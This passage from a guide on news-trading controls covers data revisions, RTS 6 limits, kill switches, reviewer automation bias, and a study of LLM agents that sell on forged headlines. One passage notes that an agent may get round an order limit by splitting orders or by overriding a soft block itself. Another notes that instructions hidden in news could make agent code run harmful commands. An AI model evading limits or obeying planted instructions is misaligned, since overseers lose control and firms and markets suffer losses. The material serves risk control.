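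An analyst would first check whether the forecasters had already allowed for the strike. If they had, the consensus of 80,000 already excludes the strikers, so adding them back would adjust for the strike twice, and the surprise stays at −1.0. If they had not, −0.25 is the fairer figure. This check takes far longer than the market takes to react, but the analyst can do it the day before by reading the forecasters' notes. The revisions are new to everyone, so the analyst can only decide in advance how large they must be to change the trade.

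Payroll figures are imprecise, however carefully they are analyzed. BLS considers a monthly change in payrolls statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000. By that standard, neither a change of 20,000 nor one of 80,000 is distinguishable from no change. Prices may still move, because traders react to the published figure.

### What the headline figure leaves out

Revisions can matter more than the new figure. BLS revises each month's payroll estimate twice, in the following two months, as late replies arrive and it recalculates the seasonal adjustment. On August 1, 2025, it reported a gain of 73,000 jobs for July, 37,000 below the consensus cited by CME Group. It also cut its estimates for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000. Together, these revisions removed 258,000 jobs, about seven times the headline shortfall. If surprises had a standard deviation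 of 60,000, the headline surprise would have been about −0.6 standard deviations, and a rule set to −1.0 would not have triggered despite the large revisions.

Bloomberg's *Biggest Job Revisions Since 2020 Expose Pitfall of Economic Data* (2025) attributes the revisions partly to seasonal adjustment and partly to low response rates. President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner after the jobs report and claimed without evidence that it was rigged. Economists widely agree that there is no evidence of interference with the data, according to Elbalad's *الاقتصاد الأمريكي أضاف وظائف أقل عن السابق مع استمرار تباطؤ سوق العمل* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report.

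Once a year BLS also makes a benchmark revision, which compares the survey with nearly complete counts from tax records. LatestLY's *US Labour Data Revised Downward by 1 Million Jobs in Historic Correction* (2026) reports that the revision on February 11, 2026, lowered employment for March 2025 by 898,000. The same release showed a gain of 130,000 jobs for January, nearly double what many economists had forecast, so a trading rule based on that gain would have treated the release as good news. News reports put the revision at either 898,000 or more than a million, depending on the period they covered, and a model reading several of them could have mistaken one revision for two.

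The preliminary benchmark of August 2026 was much smaller. Elbalad reports a reduction of 79,000 jobs overall and 178,000 in the private sector. The difference comes from an upward revision to public employment. Software that mistook the private-sector figure for the total would have more than doubled the apparent loss.

Strikes distort the payroll count twice, because strikers who receive no pay during the survey period drop out of the count and then return to it when the strike ends. In February 2026 payrolls fell by 92,000, while economists had expected a gain of about 50,000, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed. Before the jobs report came out, BLS had reported that a strike at the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente kept 31,000 people off work in the survey week.

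Adding back the 31,000 striking workers leaves a loss of 61,000 jobs, so the strike explained about a third of February's loss. With the 60,000 standard deviation from the example, the surprise shrinks from −2.4 to about −1.9, assuming the forecasts had not already allowed for the strike. The report was bad even without the strike, and BLS also revised December from a gain of 48,000 to a loss of 17,000. The workers' return should then have added about 31,000 jobs to a later month, making that month look better than it was.

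The Department of Labor's *Secretary Chavez-DeRemer statement on February jobs report* (2026) also attributes the February fall in jobs to bad winter weather. Weather can reduce employment, but a trading desk can adjust for it only if someone has estimated the number of jobs lost. Without an estimate, the desk has a reason to trade less but no basis for adjusting the figure.

A change of method can make a rise look like a fall. The February 2026 report introduced new population estimates in the household survey, the separate survey that produces the unemployment rate. A program that subtracted December's employment from January's in the updated database would have found a fall of 895,000. The new estimates alone lowered the figure by 1,432,000, and without them employment would have risen by 537,000. BLS updated January in its database but did not reissue the January news release, so the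 two had different January figures.

Seasonal adjustment removes changes that recur every year, such as extra hiring in shops before Christmas. If shops hire earlier than usual, the adjusted figures show a gain in one month and a loss in the next, even when total hiring has not changed. Comparing the adjusted and unadjusted figures with the same months in earlier years can reveal this, but it takes minutes.

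Rounding can turn a tiny difference in the inflation rate into a surprise. A monthly rate of 0.249% appears as 0.2%, and one of 0.251% appears as 0.3%. With a consensus of 0.2% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, this difference of 0.002 points changes the surprise from 0 to +1. The index levels in the tables give a more exact rate, which software can calculate immediately if the feed includes them.

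Figures in the same report may also push prices in opposite directions. In February 2026 payrolls fell, the unemployment rate barely changed at 4.4%, and average hourly pay rose by 0.4%. Falling employment tends to raise bond prices, while rising pay tends to lower them because it can add to inflation. Letting a system trade bonds on the payroll figure alone is a bet that other traders will care more about jobs than pay that morning.

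### The figures missing after the 2025 shutdown

Much of the US government closed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, because Congress had not approved its funding. BLS could not carry out its October price or household surveys. It cancelled the October inflation report and published November's on December 18. The October and November payroll figures came out together on December 16, but *US cancels release of CPI report for October because of government shutdown* (New India Abroad, 2025) says October's unemployment rate "will never be known". *Phantom Figures* (O'Trakoun, 2025) calls the gaps unprecedented.

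The November inflation report gave the level of prices but, for most series, no monthly change for October or November. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland needed those monthly rates for its inflation forecasts and had to generate them itself, as it explains in *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach* (2025). A trading rule that uses the monthly change would have had no input for those series. BLS marked missing values with a dash, which a badly written program can turn into zero. If the consensus was 0.3% and the standard deviation 0.1 percentage points, that zero would produce a surprise of −3 standard deviations and perhaps a very large order.

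A program can also skip the missing month and treat the change from September to November as a one-month change. BLS made a similar mistake in January 2026, according to *Errata*, its public list of mistakes. A box on its website presented the change in import and export prices from September to November as a one-month change. BLS removed the box on January 15.

The 2025 government shutdown affected the Consumer Price Index for months. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that, for most goods and services, the agency reused September's prices for October, a method called carry-forward. This understates inflation when prices are generally rising. For most items the effect ended when BLS collected November prices, but rents took longer because BLS visits each group of homes only every six months. It reused April's rents for the October group,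 so its rent index did not change in October.

BLS surveyed that group again in April 2026. It normally converts a six-month change in rent to a monthly one by taking the sixth root, but this time it applied the sixth root to a 12-month change. If rents were rising by 3% a year, the calculation would normally give 0.25% for the month, but in April it would give 0.49% even though rents had not accelerated. BLS had described this effect by the end of December, so a trading desk had more than three months to prepare for it. Software trained on earlier rent figures would still have treated the jump as news unless someone had adjusted the software for it.

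### The preparation sheet

A person can decide the evening before a release how the system should treat a strike or a revision, because there isn't time to weigh one against the other in the second after the release. An analyst completes the sheet below for the invented payroll report, a second person checks it, and the system loads the numbers from it.

| Entry | Payroll example |
|---|---|
| Release | Monthly jobs report, 8:30 a.m.; someone confirms the time again at 8:00 |
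| Expected range | Consensus +80,000; four forecasts in five between +30,000 and +125,000; standard deviation 60,000 |
| Known distortions | 45,000 strikers; unclear whether the forecasts allow for them, so the system calculates the surprise with and without them |
| Fields that must be present | Reference month, monthly change, unit, and old and new figures for the two previous months |
| Planned response: sell | Both surprises are −1.0 or lower, and the revisions are zero or negative |
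| Planned response: buy | Both surprises are +1.0 or higher, and the revisions are zero or positive |
| Planned response: any other outcome | No automatic order; an analyst reads the report |
| Maximum order size | $400,000, based on how much the market could absorb around recent releases |
| System stays out if | The figure arrives early; a required field is empty; the feed and the agency's website disagree; the agency postpones the release or introduces a new method |

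With this sheet, the system would not trade on the published 20,000. The surprise is −1.0 without the strike adjustment but only −0.25 with it, so the two calculations disagree. The desk gives up any profit from trading immediately. It could reasonably choose a bolder response, but it should decide before it knows the number, when nobody is tempted to explain away a bad figure or chase a moving price.

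The analyst should review the list of required fields whenever an agency changes its format. BLS's *PPI Modifies News Release Tables* announced that from February 27, 2026, three tables in its producer-price report would list different indexes. Software that reads the fifth row of a table, rather than finding the index by name, could have read the wrong figure without raising an error. The analyst should also check the agency's recent notices for planned revisions and changes of method.

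### The first seconds, minutes and hour

After the release, the time available determines who can check what.

| Time | What the desk can check | A real case where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| First seconds, by software | Release time, reference month, unit, sign, empty fields, plausible range, agreement between the feed and the agency's website | The inflation tables that went online at 7:59 in May 2024 |
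| First minutes, by a person | The text on revisions, strikes and methods; whether the main components agree | The new population estimates of February 2026 |
| First hour, by an analyst | Index levels and unadjusted figures, economists' estimates of distortions, and any correction by the agency | The two months of price changes in the January 2026 box, if the analyst recalculated them |

Software could also add the revisions to the headline figure in the first seconds after the release if they arrive in separate fields. That check would have flagged the August 2025 report. If the revisions appear only in the text, a person or a language model has to find them.

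Comparing a release's words with its numbers can catch small errors. In a July 2025 report on job openings, BLS wrote that openings in the federal government had decreased but left out the minus sign before 39,000. A program that read only the number would have recorded an increase. BLS corrected the error the next day, after any fast trade would have been over.

No check within the hour would have caught the error in the British inflation rate for April 2025. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) published an annual rate of 3.5% on May 21, while economists had expected 3.3%. On June 5, ONS (2025) announced that the Department for Transport had supplied data overstating the number of vehicles subject to first-year tax rates. The correct rate was 3.4%, according to Capital Brief's *UK revises April inflation figures after government data error* (2025), so half the apparent surprise came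 from the faulty data. Every channel had carried the same incorrect official figure, and nobody outside government could have known of the error until the announcement 15 days later. Only the limit on order size would have reduced a firm's exposure.

In line with its revisions policy, ONS (2025) left the April 2025 figures uncorrected. Unless they are corrected, the annual rate for April 2026 compares prices with a level that is slightly too high, which makes inflation look about 0.1 percentage points too low. A desk preparing for that release should have listed the error among its known distortions.

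## Automatic limits that act without waiting for a person

Limits on what a system may trade reduce a firm's loss when no check catches a problem in time, whether that problem is an error in an official statistic, a convincing forgery or a fault in the trading software.

These limits have to be automatic because software can do a lot of damage before a person reacts. Suppose a fault makes a news-trading system send ten orders a second, each for $100,000. EU rules give the firm's monitoring system up to five seconds to raise an alert, and by then $5 million of orders have gone out. If the person on duty needs another ten seconds to read the alert and stop the system, the total reaches $15 million. An automatic check on every outgoing order can stop the orders at whatever amount the firm chose beforehand.

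Automatic limits cap the loss from a bad decision, but they don't test whether the news behind it is true. An order for €80,000 of Norvane shares based on a forged press release passes every limit if its size and price are normal. A firm therefore still needs the checks on stories and statistics to make fewer bad decisions.

### What each control measures and misses

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, makes most of these controls compulsory for algorithmic trading in the EU. Article 15 requires price collars, execution throttles, and limits on order value, order volume, messages, market risk and credit risk, and Article 12 requires a kill switch. The UK kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

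| Control | What it measures | Who sets it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Distance between the order's price and a reference price | The firm; the trading venue has its own | A mistaken trade at a normal price |
| Maximum order value and volume | Money and number of shares in one order | The firm; the venue has its own | Many orders that are each below the limit |
| Message limit | New orders, changes and cancellations in a given time | The firm; the venue has its own | A single huge order, or a slow series |
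| Repeated-execution throttle | How many times a strategy has run | The firm, which also names the person who may restart it | A mistake in the first few trades |
| Position and loss limits | Holdings and losses so far | The firm's risk managers; a broker also limits its clients | Losses before the limit, and sudden price jumps |
| Stale-data check | Age of the latest prices and news | The firm, with its IT staff | An old story with a new date |
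| Kill switch | Nothing itself; a person or another limit triggers it | The firm; venues and brokers have their own | Trades already executed |

The effect of a price collar depends heavily on its reference price. If that is the last traded price, the collar moves down with a falling market. While Emulex fell from $103.94 to $43.00, a sell order 1% below the last trade would have passed a 5% collar throughout. RTS 6 requires collars that apply over a period of time as well as to single orders. A firm could, for example, refuse to sell at more than 10% below the price just before the news.

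Position limits fail if they count only executed trades. Suppose Norvane's limit is €200,000 and the system sends three orders of €80,000 before any of them has executed. Each order passes the check, and the firm ends up with a position of €240,000. RTS 6 requires firms to include every order in the calculation as soon as they send it.

The age of the last trade is a poor test for stale data, because some shares go minutes without trading. A better test is the time since the feed last sent anything, including the regular signals many feeds send to show they are working. This test would still not have caught the 2002 United article, which arrived through a working feed.

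A throttle needs a limit that fits the strategy. If a system normally trades on six news items a day, the firm might set the limit at 15. Once the system reaches that limit, RTS 6 requires it to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

Trading venues also run price collars and size limits, under rules such as *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* in the handbook of the FCA, the UK regulator. These controls can be crude. *Maximum Order Value* describes a control at the derivatives exchange Eurex that sets one limit per user, in euros, for an order in any instrument. A maximum high enough for a normal trade in a busy contract would let through a dangerous order in a quiet one. ESMA (2026) tells firms not to rely solely on the venue's controls. It expects trading, risk and compliance staff to set the firm's limits together, with support from IT, and to record the data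 behind them.

### A $50 million order in $100,000 pieces

Suppose a trader intends to buy $500,000 of shares but types two extra zeros, making the parent order $50 million. Execution software splits it into 500 child orders of $100,000 and sends one every ten seconds. The firm's limit is $250,000 per child order, so all 500 pass. Their prices are also close to the market, and six messages a minute is far below any sensible message limit. After an hour the firm has bought $36 million of shares.

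A $2 million limit on the parent order would have stopped the trade before the first child order was sent. But a parent limit alone is not enough either, because the slicing software can fail in other ways.

| Mistake | $250,000 child limit | $2 million parent limit | Running total compared with the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent is $50 million instead of $500,000 | Misses it | Blocks the parent | Misses it |
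| Software sends the $500,000 parent as one piece | Blocks the piece | Misses it | Misses it |
| Software keeps sending $100,000 pieces after the $500,000 parent is complete | Misses it | Misses it | Blocks the sixth piece |

ESMA expects firms to use all three checks. Even together, they would not catch 25 separate parent orders of $2 million each, so the firm also needs limits on its total position and on the total it trades in response to any one news item.

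### Who may change a limit

ESMA wrote its guidance after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, in which prices fell suddenly and then recovered. A Citigroup trader had overridden a series of warnings before the crash. The guidance distinguishes hard blocks, which firms must have, from soft blocks, which ESMA strongly recommends.

With a hard block at $2 million and a soft block at $1 million, an order for $1.5 million triggers a warning. The trader can still send it, but ESMA recommends requiring a deliberate step, such as entering the order again. An order for $3 million doesn't go out. The trader may not raise the limit or split the order to get under it, even with another person's consent. The firm must review the limit thoroughly before changing it, and any change should involve risk management and compliance. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if a trader or the trading desk can override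 it.

The one exception in RTS 6 lets a firm release a particular blocked order, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, if risk management verifies it and a designated person authorises it. Getting both approvals will often take too long during a fast-moving story, so a desk that expects to need larger orders should ask for a higher limit beforehand.

An LLM agent that can place its own orders may respond to the message "order exceeds limit" by trying again with smaller orders, as programs that use outside tools often do after an error. It could also override a soft block itself. The firm should count repeated attempts as one parent order and require a person's login to override a soft block. If nobody is available, the order should stay on hold.

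ESMA also wants firms to base limits on the full range of signals their systems can produce, including those from AI models that may give different outputs for the same input. The firm therefore can't base the limit on the agent's usual order of 300 shares if the agent could propose 30,000.

### Designing a kill switch

Under Article 12 of RTS 6, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. Without that information, the firm would have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty news-trading system.

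According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm with several trading systems may use several kill switches and procedures, as long as one decision can withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. The switches must also stop new orders, because a faulty system will otherwise replace the withdrawn ones.

A kill switch should work independently of the software it is meant to stop. An LLM agent may take minutes to process the instruction "stop trading" or may misinterpret it, so a separate program should cancel the agent's orders and revoke its access to the account. The same applies to an agent from an outside vendor, since ESMA expects firms to be able to suspend outsourced algorithms without the provider's consent.

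A trading venue can serve as a backup if the firm's own kill switch fails. *Risk Management Layer* (2025), from the European share-trading venue Equiduct, describes a separate feed of executed trades with an automatic kill switch. Equiduct staff can also cancel all of a participant's open orders and block new ones. But a venue can cancel only the orders on its own market. The section on escalation covers who decides to use the switch.

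### The American rule

The main American rule makes brokers responsible for automatic limits. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which covers firms that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. Their controls must systematically limit the broker's financial exposure. According to Courthouse News, the controls must block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds or fail required pre-entry regulatory checks. The rule also covers orders whose price or size looks like a mistake.

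The broker generally can't leave these controls to the customer. The National Law Review reported that, according to SEC staff, a broker may hand over specific regulatory controls only to a client that is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account. The broker's chief executive certifies the controls every year, based on periodic tests, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page for the brokers it oversees.

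The EU places its duties on the investment firm that runs the algorithm. A broker that gives clients direct access must apply separate limits that the clients can't change. RTS 6 also lists each control, while the American rule leaves more of the design to the broker.

A broker's limit may be far too high for a hedge fund or a private investor, so both need tighter limits of their own. If a fund has a $500 million credit limit, the mistaken $50 million order would pass its broker's credit check. A customer with $1,000 in an agentic account can lose all of it without owing the broker anything.

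### Controls missing from LLM trading designs

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, looked for such controls in 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the LLM. None described both recording where each news item came from and corroborating it with a second source. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration, so a halt that depends on its answer would come too late.

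Wang and Saxena had Claude Sonnet 5.5 inspect the code of the seven designs that have published it, three times each, and used pattern searches to check the most important parts. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the LLM. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the published code contains neither. Two other releases run code written by the model directly on the operator's computer, so instructions hidden in a news item could cause harmful code to run there as well as cause a bad trade.

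These releases are research prototypes, and none of them can send an order to a broker. Whoever connects one to an account could add limits at that point. Also, a low rating means only that the paper doesn't describe the control. The review is mainly a warning to people who build on this code and assume that a component called "risk manager" can block an order.

### How three models responded to false headlines

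Wang and Saxena next tested how current models handle a position they already hold. They told GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash that they owned 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon, and gave them recent prices. In half the cases they added an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. They also replayed four real hoaxes: the Emulex and AP forgeries, a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and a 2022 tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account.

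| False report | GPT-5.6 Luna sold | DeepSeek V4 Flash sold | Gemini 3.5 Flash sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet and Pentagon report | Under 2% | 99% for each | 96% and 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold, they almost always sold the whole position. Luna was much more careful with the AP and Pentagon hoaxes and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the Emulex release, which came through a press-release service. A firm that tested Luna only on social media hoaxes would have thought it much safer than it was.

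Another problem with testing on famous hoaxes is that a model may have memorized them, which wouldn't help it detect a new forgery. Gemini seems to have memorized the AP tweet hoax. When the tweet included the name "Barack Obama", Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers identified the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. The table gives its result after the researchers replaced the name with "the President".

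The models also differed when there was no news. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and its position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares. In a market with many such agents, selling like DeepSeek's could deepen a fall that began for some other reason.

### A market with hundreds of agents

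To find out, Wang and Saxena put up to 800 agents that followed the measured decisions into a simulated market. It has one share, with a constant true value of $100, and runs for an hour in one-second steps. Each second,

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise.

Here λ is how much trading one share moves the price. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when prices become volatile. Other traders, who know the true value, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

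This makes the speed of selling more important than the amount. When a program sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the other traders could absorb the sales once the price was about $2.50 too low, and the simulated price fell 2.6%. When a program sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second, the price fell 9.2%, about as much as American shares did in the flash crash of May 2010.

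Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes. Four hundred agents together hold 120,000 shares, as many as the first program sells, but after a false headline they sold them within one four-minute cycle, and the price fell 9.6%. When the agents used DeepSeek's decisions, the headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

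The researchers then added three controls. A fast freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes if the price drops within one minute by more than three standard deviations of its movement in calm conditions. Hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%. Corroboration makes agents ignore a headline that no second source confirms. The table gives the average drawdown (the largest fall below $100 during the hour) for 400 agents using DeepSeek's decisions.

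| Controls | False headline | Program sells 120,000 shares | Program sells 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

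Corroboration did not help when the agents were reacting to prices. It also has to work for nearly all the agents. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, perhaps because a second outlet had copied the first, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. With hard limits alone, the market crashed in 6% of headline runs, because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

The other two models gave almost the same result after the headline. Luna's agents had no effect on the price shocks, while Gemini's deepened the smaller fall to 4.6% and the larger one to 10.8%.

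For someone setting a loss limit, the most useful finding is that selling at the limit can turn a shock into a collapse. In the table, an agent that reaches its limit stops trading and keeps its shares. When the researchers instead tried a stop-loss that sold the position at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits. The fast freeze didn't help with the largest shock, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

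When the agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the largest shock deepened from 17.3% to 35.9%. With the freeze and hard limits, it stayed at 9.2%.

### How far the simulation applies to real markets

The simulation shows what would happen if many people's agents held the same share and read the same news. Nobody has shown that they do so today. Every agent in the main test holds the same number of shares, runs on the same four-minute cycle and sells everything in one order. When the agents' cycles varied from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 still crashed it in 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented the crash with 200 agents but not with 400.

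The simulated market is also about as deep as the market for a thinly traded share. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash. Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts, but this comparison makes the risk look more immediate than it is. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of shares, while the average Robinhood agentic account held roughly $1,000 in July. The 1,500 simulated agents would hold $45 million, nearly half of all the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts that month.

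In reality, nobody knows a share's true value, and buyers may withdraw when bad news arrives, which matters for the advice to stop instead of selling. The researchers tested a true report that cut the share's value by 8%. Agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept their shares. But the price in the simulation always returns to the true value, while a real company's share price may keep falling until the company is bankrupt. A firm that stops its system at a loss limit still has to decide soon afterwards whether to keep the shares.

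The comparison between controls is more reliable than the exact percentages. Across 15 variations of the market and the agents, the freeze and hard limits kept the drawdown within 1.1 points of what it would have been without agents. When Luna made decisions live, using the simulated prices, the market crashed as often as it had with the measured decisions. A firm can therefore reasonably adopt these two controls first, but it needs to choose the thresholds from its own data.

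### Exchange pauses

American exchanges have two kinds of automatic pause. Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) applies to individual stocks. If a large company's stock has averaged $100 over the previous five minutes, exchanges won't execute trades below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. Market-wide circuit breakers stop all stock trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 has fallen 7% since the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day.

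LULD would probably have interrupted the falls in Emulex and United shares, had it existed then. It can miss a slower fall because the five-minute average price it uses falls too. If a share drops by 1% a minute, the average is only about 2.5% above the current price, so the share can lose about 10% in ten minutes without reaching the 5% limit.

The same thing happened in the simulation, where the invented headline triggered no LULD pauses in 300 runs and the replayed hoaxes triggered none in 1,500. The larger selling program did trigger pauses, but the price still fell 12.9% with 400 DeepSeek agents, compared with 9.2% without agents.

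Market-wide circuit breakers are even less useful against a single false story. The AP tweet moved the Dow by 1%, while the first breaker requires a 7% move.

LULD's protection is also limited by time of day. It was designed for regular trading hours, but companies often publish results outside them. On August 5, 2026, the SEC approved temporary price bands for overnight trading. A firm that trades at night should check whether a band covers the shares and the venue it uses.

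Even when a trading pause works, it comes late for the firm that made the mistake. If the price falls 5% before the pause, a firm with a $2 million position has already lost $100,000, and it can't sell until trading resumes. A mistaken order that is too small to move the price won't trigger a pause.

### The cost of stopping by mistake

Tight limits also stop good trades. In a calm hour of the simulation, the fast freeze halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes each, Gemini's halts could take up 24 minutes of the hour. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five cut the average number of halts to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. At the higher threshold, the freeze and hard limits still kept each drawdown within 1.5 points of the level without agents.

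A firm can compare the cost of false halts with the losses a limit prevents. If each false halt costs $3,000 in missed trades and there are four a month, the total is $144,000 a year. That is worth paying if the limit prevents a $1 million loss at least about once every seven years.

Besides causing missed trades, a sudden stop can leave a firm with half of a trade. Suppose a system places orders to short $2 million of an airline's shares on bad news and to buy $2 million of index futures as a hedge against a rise in the whole market. The first order executes, then a kill switch cancels the second. If the market rises by 3% and the airline's shares rise with it by the same amount, the firm loses $60,000, even if it was right about the airline. The switch may also cancel orders that would have closed older positions.

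Article 14 of RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions left behind. One solution is a setting between normal trading and a full stop that lets the system send only orders that reduce the firm's risk. The software has to calculate that risk for the shares and the hedge together, or it would treat the futures order as a new position and block it.

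Orders that reduce risk also need limits on size and speed. Without them, a rule meant to close positions safely could sell everything at once, as the stop-loss did in the simulation. A faulty system may also have the wrong record of what it owns, so a separate program should get the positions from the broker's records before it allows any order through.

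## Alerts and the attention of the people who review them

The filters and limits described in earlier sections send alerts about doubtful items to a reviewer, who decides whether an order may go ahead. An alert protects the firm only if someone reads it properly, and a news-trading system can easily produce more alerts than one person can read.

### Nine real faults among 108 alerts

Suppose a system processes 2,000 news items a day and 0.5% of them are faulty, meaning that they are false or old, or that the software has misread them. That makes ten faulty items and 1,990 sound ones. The filter flags 90% of the faulty items and 5% of the sound ones, so each day it produces

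2,000 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 9 true alerts

2,000 × 0.995 × 0.05 = 99.5 false alarms.

Only about 8% of the 108 alerts identify real faults. Sound items outnumber faulty ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate on sound items produces far more false alerts than true ones. A reviewer who released every flagged order without reading it would be right 92% of the time. A firm therefore has to judge its reviewers by how many faults they catch rather than by how often they are right.

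At two minutes each, 108 alerts take about 3.6 hours to review. One person could manage that if the alerts arrived evenly, but companies tend to publish results at the same hours, and statistics come out at fixed times. If half the day's alerts arrive between 7 and 8 a.m., they take 108 minutes to review. A single reviewer finishes 30 of the 54 by 8 a.m. and needs another 48 minutes for the rest. By then a true signal may have little profit left in it, so the reviewer has reason to hurry.

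The obvious remedy is to make the threshold stricter so that the filter flags only the most suspicious items. The table shows the same filter at four thresholds, on the assumption that the suspicion scores of faulty items and sound items follow two bell curves of the same width.

| Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | Faults missed per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are true | Review time per day |
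|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.5 | 199 | 5% | 7.0 hours |
| 90% | 5% | 1.0 | 100 | 8% | 3.6 hours |
| 81% | 2% | 1.9 | 40 | 17% | 1.6 hours |
| 73% | 1% | 2.7 | 20 | 27% | 0.9 hours |

The filter in the second row flags about one more fault a day than the filter in the third, but adds two hours of review. A flagged fault still does damage if the reviewer releases the order. Suppose a reviewer with 48 alerts a day catches 80% of the faults among them, or about 6.5. With 108 alerts, the reviewer would have to catch at least 72% to stop as many. If the extra work lowers the catch rate below that, more bad trades will go through with the more sensitive filter.

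A firm can also cut the workload without changing the threshold. It can combine all the orders from one story into a single alert, and it can have the filter ignore items that don't lead to an order. If a quarter of the items lead to orders, and faults are as common among those as among the rest, the filter change reduces the 108 alerts to 27.

### Why reviewers let faults through

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. According to a summary of the research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, for example by approving a purchase of Norvane shares although the consensus on the screen is against it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine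 didn't flag it. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to examine the faults that a filter misses.

Attention fades when real faults are rare. Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s, in research on radar operators, by asking people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. Within the first half hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. People who have dismissed many false alarms also start to dismiss new alerts by habit, which is known as alert fatigue.

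In a recent experiment close to the work of a news reviewer, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the statement correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements themselves and put in errors of known types. They scored answers for the last seven tables, four of which had errors.

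| Error in the suggested figure | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as confused digits | 82% |
| Real number from the table, but for the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

People missed more than two thirds of the errors that they could catch only by applying the rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The Norvane headline poses the same difficulty, since the €48 million figure is correct and only its meaning is wrong. A reviewer's catch rate therefore depends on the kind of fault. In the earlier $2 million example, it would never be worth waiting for a reviewer who caught only 31% of false signals, because either running the trade or dropping it would always pay better.

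Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy hardly changed once the researchers controlled for other factors. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth made no difference, though a larger bonus might have. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures.

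The experiment probably doesn't capture the full effect of boredom. It was short, and more than half of the scored tables contained an error, whereas a news reviewer might find one fault in every twelve alerts.

People who supervise AI agents report losing interest. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar permission requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents that work with files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved a user who had turned on automatic approval and 31 involved a request that showed a command without making its effect clear, with some cases in both groups. The reports all describe problems, so they don't show how often approval works.

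People who turn off approvals may still supervise the software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. That may be a sensible way to supervise software whose actions are easy to undo, but a trader can't take back an executed order.

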